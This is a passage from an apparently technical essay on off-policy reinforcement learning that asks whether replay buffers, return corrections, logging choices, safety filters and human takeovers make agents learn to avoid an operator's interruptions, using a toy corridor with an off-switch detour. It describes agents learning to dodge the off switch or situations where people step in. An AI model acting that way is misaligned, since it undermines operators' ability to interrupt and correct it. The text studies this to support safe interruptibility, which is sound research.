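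V-trace's sensitivity to interruptions also depends on the target policy, and falls as that policy becomes more certain. If the target always chose Go, the formula would give Stop a probability of zero, and V-trace would value Short at 10 for any θ below 1. At θ = 0.99, V-trace would value Short at about 9.1 if the target chose Stop 0.1% of the time, compared with 1.6 if it chose Stop 5% of the time. IMPALA counters this loss of sensitivity with an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness that keeps the policy from settling too early.

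V-trace clearly helped with the problem it was designed to solve. It scored higher than the uncorrected version on all five tasks tested in simulated 3D worlds, and by a wide margin on three. In a laser tag game, for example, it averaged 31.3 points against 5.0. V-trace was also the only one of the four variants that consistently improved when half of each training batch came from a replay buffer. The scores are averages over each variant's three best settings, so they compare well-tuned agents.

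Retrace and V-trace are still in use. *rl-triton* (2026) provides fast GPU code for both and explains the difference between them as a shift by one step. Retrace estimates the value of a given action, so it starts correcting at the next action, while V-trace starts at the current one. The example shows that they also differ in what they subtract. The two look so similar in code that a programmer could swap them without noticing that only Retrace keeps its fixed point when the log is wrong. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) also notes that clipping moves V-trace's fixed point.

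### Giving up accuracy for speed

Many agents use uncorrected returns even though Retrace has the right fixed point and low variance. Rowland and colleagues explain this with their three-way trade-off. Plain importance sampling has no bias and spreads rewards quickly, but it is very noisy. Retrace is less noisy, but its small traces cut off later rewards, so each update removes less of the error than an uncorrected return would.

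Tang (2020), in *Self-Imitation Learning via Generalized Lower Bound Q-learning*, gives the same explanation for why uncorrected returns often beat Retrace on difficult tasks. Tang also suggests that designers worry less about noise than theory recommends because they can reduce it with larger training batches, which don't reduce bias or lengthen short traces.

Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton's mountain car experiments show how much the lost speed can matter. The table gives average scores per episode for 20-step returns, where higher is better.

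| Method | First 50 episodes | Last 50 episodes | All 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected Q-learning | −305 | −128 | −154 |
| Retrace | −836 | −137 | −236 |
| Tree backup | −904 | −129 | −243 |

The three methods scored similarly by the end, and most of the difference between them arose early, as one would expect if Retrace and tree backup mainly learn more slowly. But short traces may not fully explain the difference. Like DQN, these agents compute their targets with an older copy of the network, the target network, which they refresh at intervals. Refreshing it every 2,000 steps instead of every 500 lowered Retrace's overall score by 118 points and uncorrected Q-learning's by only 9. Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton suggest that the corrected methods' scores drop more because these methods take more estimates from the outdated copy.

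Retrace did better on Atari games. Munos and colleagues compared it with tree backup, Q(λ) and one-step Q-learning on 60 games, using short sequences from a replay buffer. Retrace performed best on 30 games and tree backup on 15, and both learned much faster than Q-learning at first. However, they did not test uncorrected n-step returns, which later became the main competitor.

Rowland and colleagues then looked for a compromise. Their α-Retrace applies Retrace to a target that is deliberately closer to the data:

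new target = α × original target + (1 − α) × behaviour policy.

With α = 1 this is ordinary Retrace. Lower values give larger traces and faster learning, but they make the fixed point depend on the operator again. In the corridor with a greedy original target and α = 0.5, Short is worth 7.4 at θ = 0.5, so the agent takes Button, which is worth 8. Rowland and colleagues prove that some α below 1 leaves the agent's best choices unchanged, provided that each state has a single best action. In the corridor, any α of 0.8 or more works at every interruption rate, because Go then keeps a probability of at least 0.8 and Short is never worth less than Button.

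The designer wouldn't normally know that number in advance. C-trace instead adjusts α automatically toward a chosen speed of learning. Rowland and colleagues set that speed to match an uncorrected ten-step return and tested C-trace on 57 Atari games. In R2D2, a large agent that gathers data with many copies of itself, C-trace did as well as or better than both uncorrected returns and Retrace. In a DQN agent, C-trace learned about as fast as uncorrected returns and reached a better final score. The results average only two runs per game for R2D2 and three for DQN.

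C-trace's way of choosing α could cause problems with an off switch. More interruptions widen the gap between the policies, which shortens the traces. To keep up its speed, C-trace then has to lower α, which moves its target towards the executed policy. Suppose, as a simplification, that it keeps the average trace in Corridor at 0.9 or more. At θ = 0.1 it can use an α of about 0.69, and Short is worth 9.55. At θ = 0.5 it has to reduce α to about 0.19, which lowers the value of Short to 5.75. The agent switches to Button at a θ of about 0.26. Rowland and colleagues did not test C-trace with an operator.

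Storing the wrong probabilities, which makes V-trace fully sensitive to interruptions, has the opposite effect on α-Retrace. If the log contains the agent's own policy, α-Retrace mixes the greedy policy with that one, and the target no longer depends on the operator. Short is then worth between 9.5 and 10 for every α, and the agent takes Short. However, α-Retrace may lose its guarantee of convergence.

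Recent work has not removed the trade-off. *MINT* (2026) still describes a choice between conservative methods such as Retrace, which may weaken signals from distant rewards, and less conservative ones, which may add bias or need extra conditions to remain stable. Off-policy learning can also diverge because most deep learning agents treat the update target as a fixed number, even though it depends on the same network as the estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by extending methods with stronger convergence guarantees to multi-step returns, with one version for replayed data and another for agents that learn from each step as it arrives.

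## Does a buffer full of old experience matter?

Most deep Q-learning agents learn mainly from actions chosen by older versions of their policy. They store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random batches from it. Once the buffer is full, each new step replaces the oldest. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, define the age of a stored step as the number of updates the learner has made since the agent took it. DQN's buffer holds a million steps and its learner makes one update for every four steps, so the oldest step in a full buffer is 250,000 updates old. According to Panahi, Ashrafi and Du (2026), in *Endpoint Replay*, nearly every off-policy deep learning agent still stores and samples experience this way.

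### Records that stay true

A one-step Q-learner stores the state, the executed action, the reward and the next state. If the agent once earned 10 for Go in Corridor, that record is still accurate 250,000 updates later, even if the operator has since changed θ. The rest of the update target is the highest estimate in the next state, which the learner looks up again each time it replays the record. One-step Q-learning with a table of estimates therefore still passes El Mhamdi and colleagues' neutrality test when it learns from a buffer.

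Replay can even offset some of the delay that interruptions cause. At θ = 0.99, the agent executes Go on only about one in 105 visits to Corridor. With a learning rate of 0.1, using that step once raises the estimate for Go from 0 to 1. DQN with its usual settings uses each step about eight times, and eight uses would raise the estimate to 5.7.

Old records do become false if the world changes. When the worn motor turned 30% of recorded Go commands into Stop, Q-learning valued Go at 7 and the agent took Button. After a repair, the buffer still contains the old failures, so the value of Go is an average over old and new records. It rises above 8, and the agent returns to Short, only once a third of the stored Go commands were recorded after the repair.

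### Records that carry an old policy with them

Sarsa's update also needs the next action, and in Hernandez-Garcia and Sutton's experiments that action came from the buffer. If an operator had been present, the operator could have chosen it. In the corridor, Sarsa's value for Short then becomes 9.5 × (1 − average θ), where θ is averaged over all the visits to Corridor in the buffer.

The agent therefore responds late when the operator's habits change. Suppose the buffer holds the last 1,000 episodes, the agent's estimates always reflect its contents, and an operator who has never interfered starts to force Stop half the time. The agent switches to Button after about 320 episodes. If the operator stops interfering much later, the agent takes about 680 episodes to return to Short. Expected Sarsa avoids this delay if it recomputes its average from the agent's current probabilities whenever it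 replays a step.

Multi-step Q-learning has the same problem as Sarsa, because its targets contain rewards that followed from old actions. The agent's own past actions can matter as much as the operator's. Many agents start training with completely random actions and explore less as they learn. If half the stored visits to Corridor date from that random phase and half from when ε was 0.1, two-step Q-learning values Short at (5 + 9.5)/2 = 7.25, and the agent takes Button because it often chose Stop during the random phase.

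Panahi and colleagues expect this bias to be pessimistic in general, because older policies were usually worse, and suggest it as one reason designers rarely set n above 3 or 5. They replace the ordinary average with an expectile, which gives more weight to outcomes above it than to outcomes below. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, chosen here for illustration, Short is worth 8.9 at θ = 0.5 instead of 4.75, and the agent switches to Button only when θ exceeds about 0.68. But an expectile would also play down low rewards caused by bad luck, such as random obstacles, just as it does those caused by a forced Stop. Their proof that the method finds the best policy covers only worlds without randomness.

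An algorithm can also store its estimates along with the experience. *Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) saves an advantage with each step, an estimate of how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. A network learns the average of these labels, old and new, and its output determines the policy. Unlike the targets in Q-learning, which the algorithm recomputes at every replay, a stored label never changes. An interruption that lowered the label for Short would therefore influence the policy until that label left the buffer. The method still scored higher than PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, on six of eight simulated robot tasks and eight of twelve Atari games.

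Reusing a buffer creates a further problem for importance sampling. *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Hao et al., 2022) proves that importance sampling overestimates a policy's return on average if the learner chose that policy for its high estimated return on the same data. Such a policy favours actions that turned out well by chance in the stored runs, perhaps because the operator happened to interrupt few of them.

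### Larger and older buffers in practice

Fedus and colleagues varied the size of the buffer and the age of its contents separately, using a version of Rainbow with three-step returns on 14 Atari games. With a million stored steps, making the oldest policy in the buffer ten times older lowered the median score by 57%, and making it a tenth as old raised the score by 17%. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of age, because every agent made the same number of updates. To do so, the agent with the newer buffer had to collect ten times the usual amount of experience, while the agent with the older buffer collected a tenth of the usual amount.

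A cleaner comparison enlarges the buffer tenfold without changing how often the learner updates. The agent collects the same amount of experience, but the oldest data in the buffer comes from a policy that is 2.5 million updates old. DQN's score changed by only 0.1%, which fits the idea that the age of the data hardly affects a one-step learner, although scores only indirectly measure what it has learned.

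Rainbow's score rose by 28.7% with a larger buffer. This is more surprising, because older data should increase the bias in its three-step returns. Fedus and colleagues added Rainbow's components to DQN one at a time, then removed them from Rainbow one at a time, on 20 games. Only multi-step returns determined whether an agent gained from a larger buffer. A larger, more varied buffer seems to help partly by compensating for the extra noise in these returns. When the experimenters made the games less random, the gain shrank but did not disappear.

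An engineer who tunes for score would therefore tend to combine multi-step returns with a large buffer. In the corridor, that combination lets interruptions into the targets and keeps them there longest. With 10,000 stored episodes instead of 1,000, a two-step learner would need about 6,800 episodes to return to Short after the operator gave up.

Fresh data did not help everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, a Rainbow agent with ten million stored steps did worse when all those steps came from recent policies.

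### When states share parameters

Even one-step Q-learning can become sensitive to interruptions when a neural network replaces the table. Suppose the network cannot distinguish Corridor from a loading bay where Go earns 6.5, and so has one estimate for Go in both. The agent visits the bay in other episodes, and the buffer contains as many visits to one place as to the other. The estimate converges to the average reward for Go, weighted by how often Go appears in each place.

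Without an operator, this average is (10 + 6.5)/2 = 8.25, and the agent takes Short. When θ = 0.5 in Corridor, the buffer contains half as many Go records from that state, so the average falls to (10 + 2 × 6.5)/3 = 7.67 and the agent takes Button. The interruptions changed the mixture of states in the buffer, even though every record and target is correct.

The agent can keep preferring Button even after the operator stops interrupting it. Once it prefers Button, it enters Corridor in 5% of the episodes that begin at Start, instead of 95%. If the buffer then fills with new data, Go records from the bay outnumber those from Corridor by 19 to 1. The shared estimate is then only about 6.7, so the agent keeps taking Button. A real network would usually distinguish the two places at least partly, which would weaken the effect.

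Fresh data from the agent's own policy does not always correct such errors. Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?*, give an example with seven states arranged as a tree. The agent visits the leaves least often, and the network shares parameters between the leaves and other states. Errors at the leaves persist, and bootstrapping spreads them back towards the root, however closely the network fits its targets. The same network learns the right values if the learner updates the leaves first and works backwards.

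Interruptions that cut episodes short would make distant states even rarer. Kumar and Gupta's remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to records whose targets are probably wrong. Across six simulated robot tasks, it improved the success rate of a standard off-policy algorithm by about 50% on average.

Panahi and colleagues found a related failure when they tried to shrink the buffer. They took 1,000 steps from a trained agent playing a pinball-like game and kept every tenth one. The targets used values of states that no remaining record updated, and the learner diverged. A second learner had as many records, but each covered ten steps and ended where the next began. It learned the correct values. An operator who always forces Stop creates a similar gap, because no record updates the estimate for Go in Corridor. In a network, that estimate would still change as training changed the estimates for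 similar states.

### Learning from another agent's actions

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well an agent learns from data it did not produce. They trained pairs of agents using Double DQN, a variant of DQN. In each pair, an active agent chose the actions that produced the training data. A passive agent trained on the same batches in the same order but started from a different random network. The passive agent generally did much worse on a set of 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two agents' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average.

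Bootstrapping was not the main cause, because the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games when both networks trained towards the same targets, computed from the active agent's network. In another design, the experimenters copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on new data from the original. The copy started with a good policy but soon lost it in most games, even when Sarsa's update replaced Q-learning's.

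Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failures to gaps in the data combined with the way networks generalise. A good agent rarely takes inferior actions, so a network has to estimate their values from other cases, and one overestimate can change the greedy action. An active agent corrects the mistake by taking that action and getting a low reward, but a passive agent's mistake doesn't generate the data needed to correct it. The problem would go away if the values were stored in a table and there was enough data on every action.

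An operator who often overrides an agent makes it partly passive. In the experiment, the gap narrowed substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions, and it vanished at 50%. By analogy, an agent interrupted half the time might still produce enough data to correct itself, while one interrupted 99% of the time might not. The analogy is loose because the experiment mixed the data across the whole game, while an operator usually intervenes only in some states.

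The operator's choice of actions also matters. When the active agent explored more randomly, the passive agent's score improved relative to the active agent's. An operator who tries varied actions might therefore fill gaps in the data that would remain if the operator always forced Stop.

None of these experiments included an operator. In an informal notebook, now outdated, Möhn trained Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a multi-step form of Sarsa, to balance a pole on a moving cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart went too far to the right. The cart's average position was further left with interruptions than without them, at −0.16 instead of −0.07 for Q-learning and −0.12 instead of −0.06 for Sarsa(λ). But the interruptions ended the episode instead of replacing an action, so the theory does not predict that Q-learning would ignore them. Möhn drew almost no conclusions from the results.

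### A policy that changes with every update

An agent's policy can change much faster than the age of its replay buffer suggests. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), found that a single update changes the greedy action in about 10% of states in a typical DQN run on Atari. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median guess was 1,000. Over a whole training run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

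Most of these changes probably do not improve the policy. In Pong, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions after the agent's score had stopped rising. Schaul and colleagues think churn requires both noisy updates and a network in which every update can affect every state. When they froze all but the last layer, churn fell sharply. Churn was also lower in states with a larger gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, so the greedy action in Corridor, Go, would probably change less often than average.

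Churn means that data only a few updates old can already be off-policy. This is a problem for corrections such as Retrace, which cut a return short when the stored action differs from the current greedy one. If each greedy action had an independent 10% chance of changing, a single update would cut returns to about ten steps on average. Schaul and colleagues suggest that uncorrected returns do well partly because most changes are between actions of nearly equal value, so the cuts are unnecessary.

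Churn also helps agents explore. In many games, DQN learned well without any deliberate random moves after the first 2% of training. Performance often collapsed when the experimenters also reduced churn in the agent's behaviour by letting it act on an older copy of the network. Later work treats churn more as a defect. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes a cycle in which changes in the values and changes in the policy reinforce each other and bias later updates. It reports better performance when a simple method reduces both kinds of change.

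None of the value learners discussed so far accounts for how its next update will change the policy. Q-learning's target assumes that the agent will act greedily on its current estimates from the next step onwards, although the next update may change a tenth of those greedy actions. Sarsa's targets reflect only churn that has already happened. If Stop had been the greedy action on 10% of recent visits to Corridor, Sarsa would value Short at 8.6 instead of 9.5, just as if the agent had explored more.

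### Cooperating with a past self

An average over past policies can still make an agent look as if it were planning for its future self. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a game in which the reward depends on the agent's present action and its previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
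|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. The agent does not observe its previous action. The experimenters set γ to 0, so the agent should consider only the immediate reward and always defect. Even so, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents learned to cooperate most of the time.

Their estimates were plain averages over all past experience, as with a buffer that never discards anything. Suppose half of that experience comes from a period when the agent cooperated 95% of the time, and half from a period when it cooperated 5% of the time. In the combined data, cooperation mostly follows cooperation, and defection mostly follows defection. The average reward is about −0.10 for cooperating and −0.41 for defecting, so cooperating looks better, even though defecting would look better by 0.5 in data from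 either period alone.

The result depended on an unusual start, in which the experimenters gave the agent one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting and began the game as if it had just cooperated. Without this, every agent learned to defect. But the example does show that a one-step record keeps its meaning only if the state includes everything that affects the reward and the next state, which the claim about old records assumes. An operator who reacts to the agent's recent behavior could mislead a Q-learner in the same way if the state doesn't include that behavior.

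### Q-learning without the buffer

Some recent Q-learning agents work without a large buffer. PQN, introduced in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024), runs many copies of the environment at once and trains only on the latest experience from them. It rescales the signals inside the network to keep training stable. PQN needed somewhat more experience than Rainbow to reach the same median score on 57 Atari games, but trained about 50 times faster. Adding a million-step buffer left the final score unchanged but made training take about six times as long, probably because of slow memory access.

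The operator's interruptions appear in fresh data too, so training only on fresh data does not make PQN ignore them. PQN uses the same mixture of return lengths as Peng's Q(λ), and λ = 0.65 worked best. In the two-choice corridor at θ = 0.5, that λ gives Short a value of 0.65 × 4.75 + 0.35 × 10, or about 6.6, so the agent takes Button. One-step Q-learning (λ = 0) would avoid this, but Gallici and colleagues found that it scored significantly lower.

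Streaming agents such as Stream-Q go further and discard each step after a single use. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) suggests that this could help them adapt quickly when the environment changes, since they have no stale data to unlearn. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) notes that some robot tasks, such as walking on four legs, remain hard to learn from scratch this way. It says the field moved to buffers partly because training was unstable without them and partly because experience is costly to collect.

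## What should be recorded when the agent is overridden?

An agent's program has to record each step before the agent can learn from it, whether the agent learns from a large buffer or from each step as it arrives. After an override, the program can store either the action the agent proposed or the action actually executed. If the override also ended the episode, the program has to record whether the task was over or was only cut short. These choices can make Q-learning avoid interruptions or make an on-policy learner ignore them.

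### Proposed and executed actions

Q-learning values Short at 10 only if its log contains executed actions. Suppose the log contains proposed actions instead, and the operator forces Stop half the time. Each logged Go is then followed by a reward of 10 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. Q-learning therefore values both Go and Short at 5, so the agent takes Button. More generally, if θ is the interruption rate, Q-learning values Short at 10 × (1 − θ), and the agent switches to Button when θ passes 0.2. Sarsa with executed actions switches at about 0.16, so logging proposals makes Q-learning almost as sensitive to interruptions as Sarsa.

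When the log records the actions the agent proposed, the algorithm still works correctly but solves a different problem. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sets out the difference for a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions. After the filter blocks an action, the next state and reward in the log come from the replacement. Q-learning therefore looks for the best policy in an environment that includes the filter. Langlois and Everitt use the same effect on purpose when they propose recording the agent's choice before the whisky can change it.

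A typical program passes an action to the environment and then saves that same action, so it can easily log proposals by accident. Langlois and Everitt's version of Q-learning instead passes its whole policy to the environment and reads back the action the environment carried out.

Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code for this reason. In the off-switch gridworld, when an agent in the interruption cell tries to go left, towards the goal, the interruption mechanism replaces that action with "up", which leaves the agent in place. After the change, Rainbow learned from the action "up" instead of "left".

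They published no results for the unchanged code, but a rough calculation suggests that the agent would have made the detour over the button. An interrupted agent stays in the cell for the rest of a 100-step episode and loses a point per step. A log of proposed actions would therefore contain around 90 records of left keeping the agent in place for every record of left taking it towards the goal. With the agents' discount of 0.99, one-step Q-learning would give left a negative value in that cell. So Rainbow's result depended on which action was logged as well as on its update rule.

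### True endings and cut-offs

The log also needs a flag for the end of an episode. After a true ending there is nothing more to earn, so the update target contains only the last reward. But many training programs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent can start again somewhere else. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if the task itself has no time limit, the learner should go on bootstrapping at such a cut-off:

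target = r, if the environment ended the episode;
target = r + γ V(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit.

They extend the rule to any early ending that the environment did not cause. None of their examples involves an operator, but the rule would also apply when an operator ends an episode early.

Suppose a forced Stop leaves the agent in Corridor and ends the episode with no reward. An actor-critic agent learns one value, V, for Corridor, and its own policy chooses Go 95% of the time. If the log marks interruptions as true endings, V settles at 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.75, and the agent takes Button. If the log marks them as cut-offs, V settles where

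V = 0.5 × 9.5 + 0.5 × V,

which gives V = 9.5, and the agent takes Short. The result is the same for any θ below 1. An on-policy learner has become indifferent to the operator because of a single bit in the log.

The table gives the calculated value of Short at θ = 0.5 for each combination of choices.

| Action in the log | Flag after an interruption | Q-learning | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
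| Executed | True ending | 10 | 4.75 |
| Executed | Cut-off | 10 | 9.5 |
| Proposed | True ending | 5 | 4.75 |
| Proposed | Cut-off | 10 | 9.5 |

In the last row, the cut-off flag makes up for logging the wrong action. Q-learning attributes the interruption to Go but fills in the missing reward with its own estimate for Corridor. The flag also helps with multi-step returns. When two-step Q-learning uses executed actions, the flag raises its value for Short from 4.75 to 9.75, because the target no longer treats an interruption as a loss.

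As a side effect, the second row makes each forced Stop look like a move that leads back to Corridor, so Q-learning assigns Stop a value of about 9.5 instead of 0. Go is still better, at 10, but the gap shrinks to about 0.005 at θ = 0.99, so a neural network could easily rank the two actions in the wrong order.

Discounting also weakens the protection, because each cut-off multiplies the estimate by γ again. With γ = 0.99, the actor-critic agent switches to Button when θ exceeds about 0.95. This matters if the off switch is supposed to work almost every time.

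A cut-off also hides whatever made the operator step in. Without discounting, the update for an interrupted step compares V with itself, so the error is zero, which has the same effect as deleting the step. Orseau and Armstrong's warning about deleted data therefore applies. If a forklift blocks the corridor in half the runs and the operator intervenes every time, the agent values Corridor at 9.5 from the clear runs alone. Without the operator, it would earn 4.75 on average. Leike and colleagues mention a proposal by Riedl and Harrison to continue an interrupted episode in simulation, which could avoid the error if the simulation included the forklift.

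### What the flag does in practice

Pardo and colleagues tested cut-offs mainly with PPO on simulated robots. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the agent that bootstrapped at cut-offs learned to hop for at least a million steps, even when its training episodes lasted only 200. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The bootstrapping agent reached far more targets than standard PPO.

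A wrong flag can also make old experience misleading, even for one-step Q-learning. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, Pardo and colleagues found that tabular Q-learning got worse quickly as its replay buffer grew if it treated time limits as true endings. When it treated them as cut-offs, buffer size made almost no difference. Pardo and colleagues explain that the places where an agent runs out of time change as it learns, so old records of time-outs become obsolete. Records of an operator's interruptions would become obsolete in the same way in a log that combined proposed actions with true endings, because they would reflect an old θ.

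When a time limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time is left. Given this information, the Hopper agent threw itself forward just before the end to gain some distance. An agent that knows about a nightly shutdown could similarly prepare for it, as Orseau and Armstrong wanted.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how the design of simulated environments affects walking robots, also reports significant improvements from treating the time limit as a cut-off, especially for two robots that often reach it. It adds that researchers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented. Readers may therefore be unable to tell how a trained agent would have learned from an interruption. Developers of language models face a similar choice when an answer exceeds its length limit.

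### Safety filters

Researchers who build safety filters usually record the action the agent proposed. Krasowski and colleagues list 17 general-purpose methods that replace an unsafe action or move it to the nearest safe one. Five of these record the proposed action, and another six record it together with a penalty. Only two record the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, filter only after training, or have no entry for what they record.

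Krasowski and colleagues also compared the options on a simulated drone that could move only in a vertical plane and had to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. A filter replaced each unsafe action with a random safe one. They trained each algorithm ten times with each kind of log, then measured how often the filter still replaced actions. TD3 and SAC in the table are off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, such as motor forces.

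| Algorithm | Usual label | Log of executed actions | Log of proposals | Proposals with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | on-policy | 86% | 23% | 10% |
| PPO, discrete actions | on-policy | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| TD3 | off-policy | 7% | 12% | 13% |
| SAC | off-policy | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| DQN | off-policy | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of what to log greatly affected PPO but had little effect on the other algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues explain that PPO assumes its data come from its current policy, but the filter may substitute actions that policy would hardly ever choose. A log of executed actions also omits the blocked proposals, so no logged data directly lower their probability. The researchers recommend using the penalty where possible and logging executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

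With discrete actions, PPO mostly failed to learn the task. Its average reward was −0.42 when it learned from executed actions and −0.13 when it learned from proposals, so its 82% and 86% are not evidence of a healthy indifference to the filter. The off-policy results don't confirm the corridor calculation either, since logging proposals did not clearly make those agents avoid the filter more. That may be because the task rewards a drone for hovering steadily, and a steady drone seldom needs the filter. An agent that ignored the filter would then behave much like one that avoided it. A better test would offer a detour, as the off-switch gridworld does.

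The effect of the recommended penalty also depends on which action the log contains. Suppose the operator in the corridor example subtracts 2 points for each override. If the log records proposed actions, Go is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4, and the agent takes Button. If it records executed actions, the penalty applies to Stop, and Stop's value drops to about −1.9. Go stays at 10, so Q-learning takes Short as if there were no penalty. An engineer who wants the agent to avoid overrides has to attach the penalty to the proposed action.

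### Masking actions in advance

A program can also rule out actions before the agent chooses. This technique, called invalid action masking, is common in game-playing agents. Huang and Ontañón studied it in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020). A policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Masking replaces the score of a forbidden action with a large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero.

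Since the program applies the mask itself, the agent's own policy and the executed policy are the same again. Huang and Ontañón prove that the usual policy update is then correct for the masked policy, as long as the program also learns with the masked probabilities. They use the term "naive masking" for choosing actions with the masked probabilities but learning with the original ones. A program that does this logs the right action with the wrong probability, which can also make importance ratios wrong.

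Researchers trained PPO to harvest resources in a simple strategy game on maps of four sizes, with four runs per setting. With correct masking, the agent scored 40 points on every map. With naive masking, it scored about as well or better, but its policy changed far more at each update. On the largest map, it took 49% of the training time to reach 40 points, compared with 18% for correct masking. Agents that could choose invalid actions but were penalized for them did well only on the smallest map and never averaged more than 1 point on the others.

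Huang and Ontañón also removed the mask after training. The average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the two largest, where the agent made many invalid choices. Correct masking therefore produces a policy meant to be used with the mask on. This makes sense for the rules of a game, but an operator may want the agent to learn as if the interruptions would stop.

Masking can make Q-learning sensitive to an operator even when the log is otherwise right. Krasowski and colleagues describe a version of DQN whose update target takes the highest estimate among the allowed actions only. If the operator interrupts by masking Go on half the visits to Corridor, the target for Short is 10 on half the visits and 0 on the others, when only Stop is allowed. Short is then worth 5, so the agent takes Button. If the target ignored the mask, Short would still be worth 10.

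### When a person takes over a robot

In robot learning, a person often overrides the agent to help it. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person can take control of a robot arm with a hand-held device during training. The learner uses these corrections as off-policy data. Half of each training batch comes from a store of usually 20 to 30 demonstrations, and half from experience collected during training. The agent is rewarded only for completing the task, which a separately trained image classifier detects.

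HIL-SERL's update target draws the next action from the robot's current policy, as Safe Sarsa does. A takeover therefore affects which states and actions the data cover, but not the target, provided the log records the person's action. Suppose a beginner robot chooses Go on half its visits to Corridor, and a person takes over on half the visits and always chooses Go. Sarsa would value Corridor at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the robot might come to prefer places where people help it. HIL-SERL's target gives 5, which is what the robot would earn alone. If the log recorded the robot's proposed actions instead, Stop would appear to earn 10 whenever the person corrected it, and its value would rise from 0 to 5.

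Luo and colleagues used the system to train robots to assemble parts of a computer, fit a timing belt and knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, after which the robots succeeded almost every time. On average, the success rate was about twice that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data. People had to take over less and less as training went on.

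Several newer methods build on HIL-SERL. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that such systems treat every recorded step alike, so the learner credits the wrong steps in a successful run that included takeovers. A one-step learner that stores its values in a table and has unlimited data would not need a record of who chose each action, because the action has the same consequences either way. But a robot with an hour or two of experience may well benefit from that record.

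*ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. It tracks the success rate without help and the intervention rate, the average share of each episode under human control. The intervention rate can fall because the robot needs less help or because it has learned to avoid situations in which people step in. Testing the final policy without a person helps distinguish between these explanations.

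Other systems use the takeover itself as a signal. *Res-HIL* (2026) adjusts the reward according to when the person intervened, and also trains the robot to copy the person's actions. Like any penalty for interruptions, this can teach even an off-policy learner to avoid takeovers, sometimes in ways as unhelpful as the simulated landing craft staying in the air. *Res-HIL* keeps a pretrained policy fixed and learns only corrections to it, so the robot probably has less freedom to learn such behavior.

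## What does PPO's clipping correct for?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) takes many learning steps on each batch of data, so its policy changes while the data stay the same. An importance ratio corrects for part of that change, and clipping removes the incentive for large policy changes. But the ratio compares two versions of the agent's own policy, so it doesn't account for what an operator did. In the corridor example with θ = 0.5, PPO values Short at 4.75, as Sarsa does, and its agent learns to take Button.

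### The policy gradient and the advantage

A policy gradient method adjusts the parameters of the policy itself, making an action more probable if it turned out better than expected. The advantage measures how much better:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the average value of the policy's actions in that state.

Suppose there is no operator and the policy chooses Go on 70% of visits to Corridor. V(Corridor) is then 7, so Go has an advantage of 3 and Stop has an advantage of −7. The learner averages

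A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)

over its data and moves the parameters in the resulting direction. The second factor is the direction that raises the logarithm of the action's probability fastest. If the policy has one parameter for Corridor, the log-odds of Go, this factor is 0.3 for Go and −0.7 for Stop. The average is 0.7 × 3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−7) × (−0.7) = 2.1, so Go becomes more probable.

Subtracting V reduces noise but does not change the average. With V set to 0, the result would still be 0.7 × 10 × 0.3 = 2.1. The average stays the same only if the actions in the data come from the policy that the learner is adjusting.

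PPO has to estimate the advantages. It usually adds up temporal-difference errors, with later ones counting less:

A = δ₀ + γλ δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …, where δ_t = r_(t+1) + γ V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t).

A common choice for λ is 0.95, so the estimate depends mostly on observed rewards. It uses long multi-step returns and does not correct for the actions that produced the later rewards.

### The clipped objective

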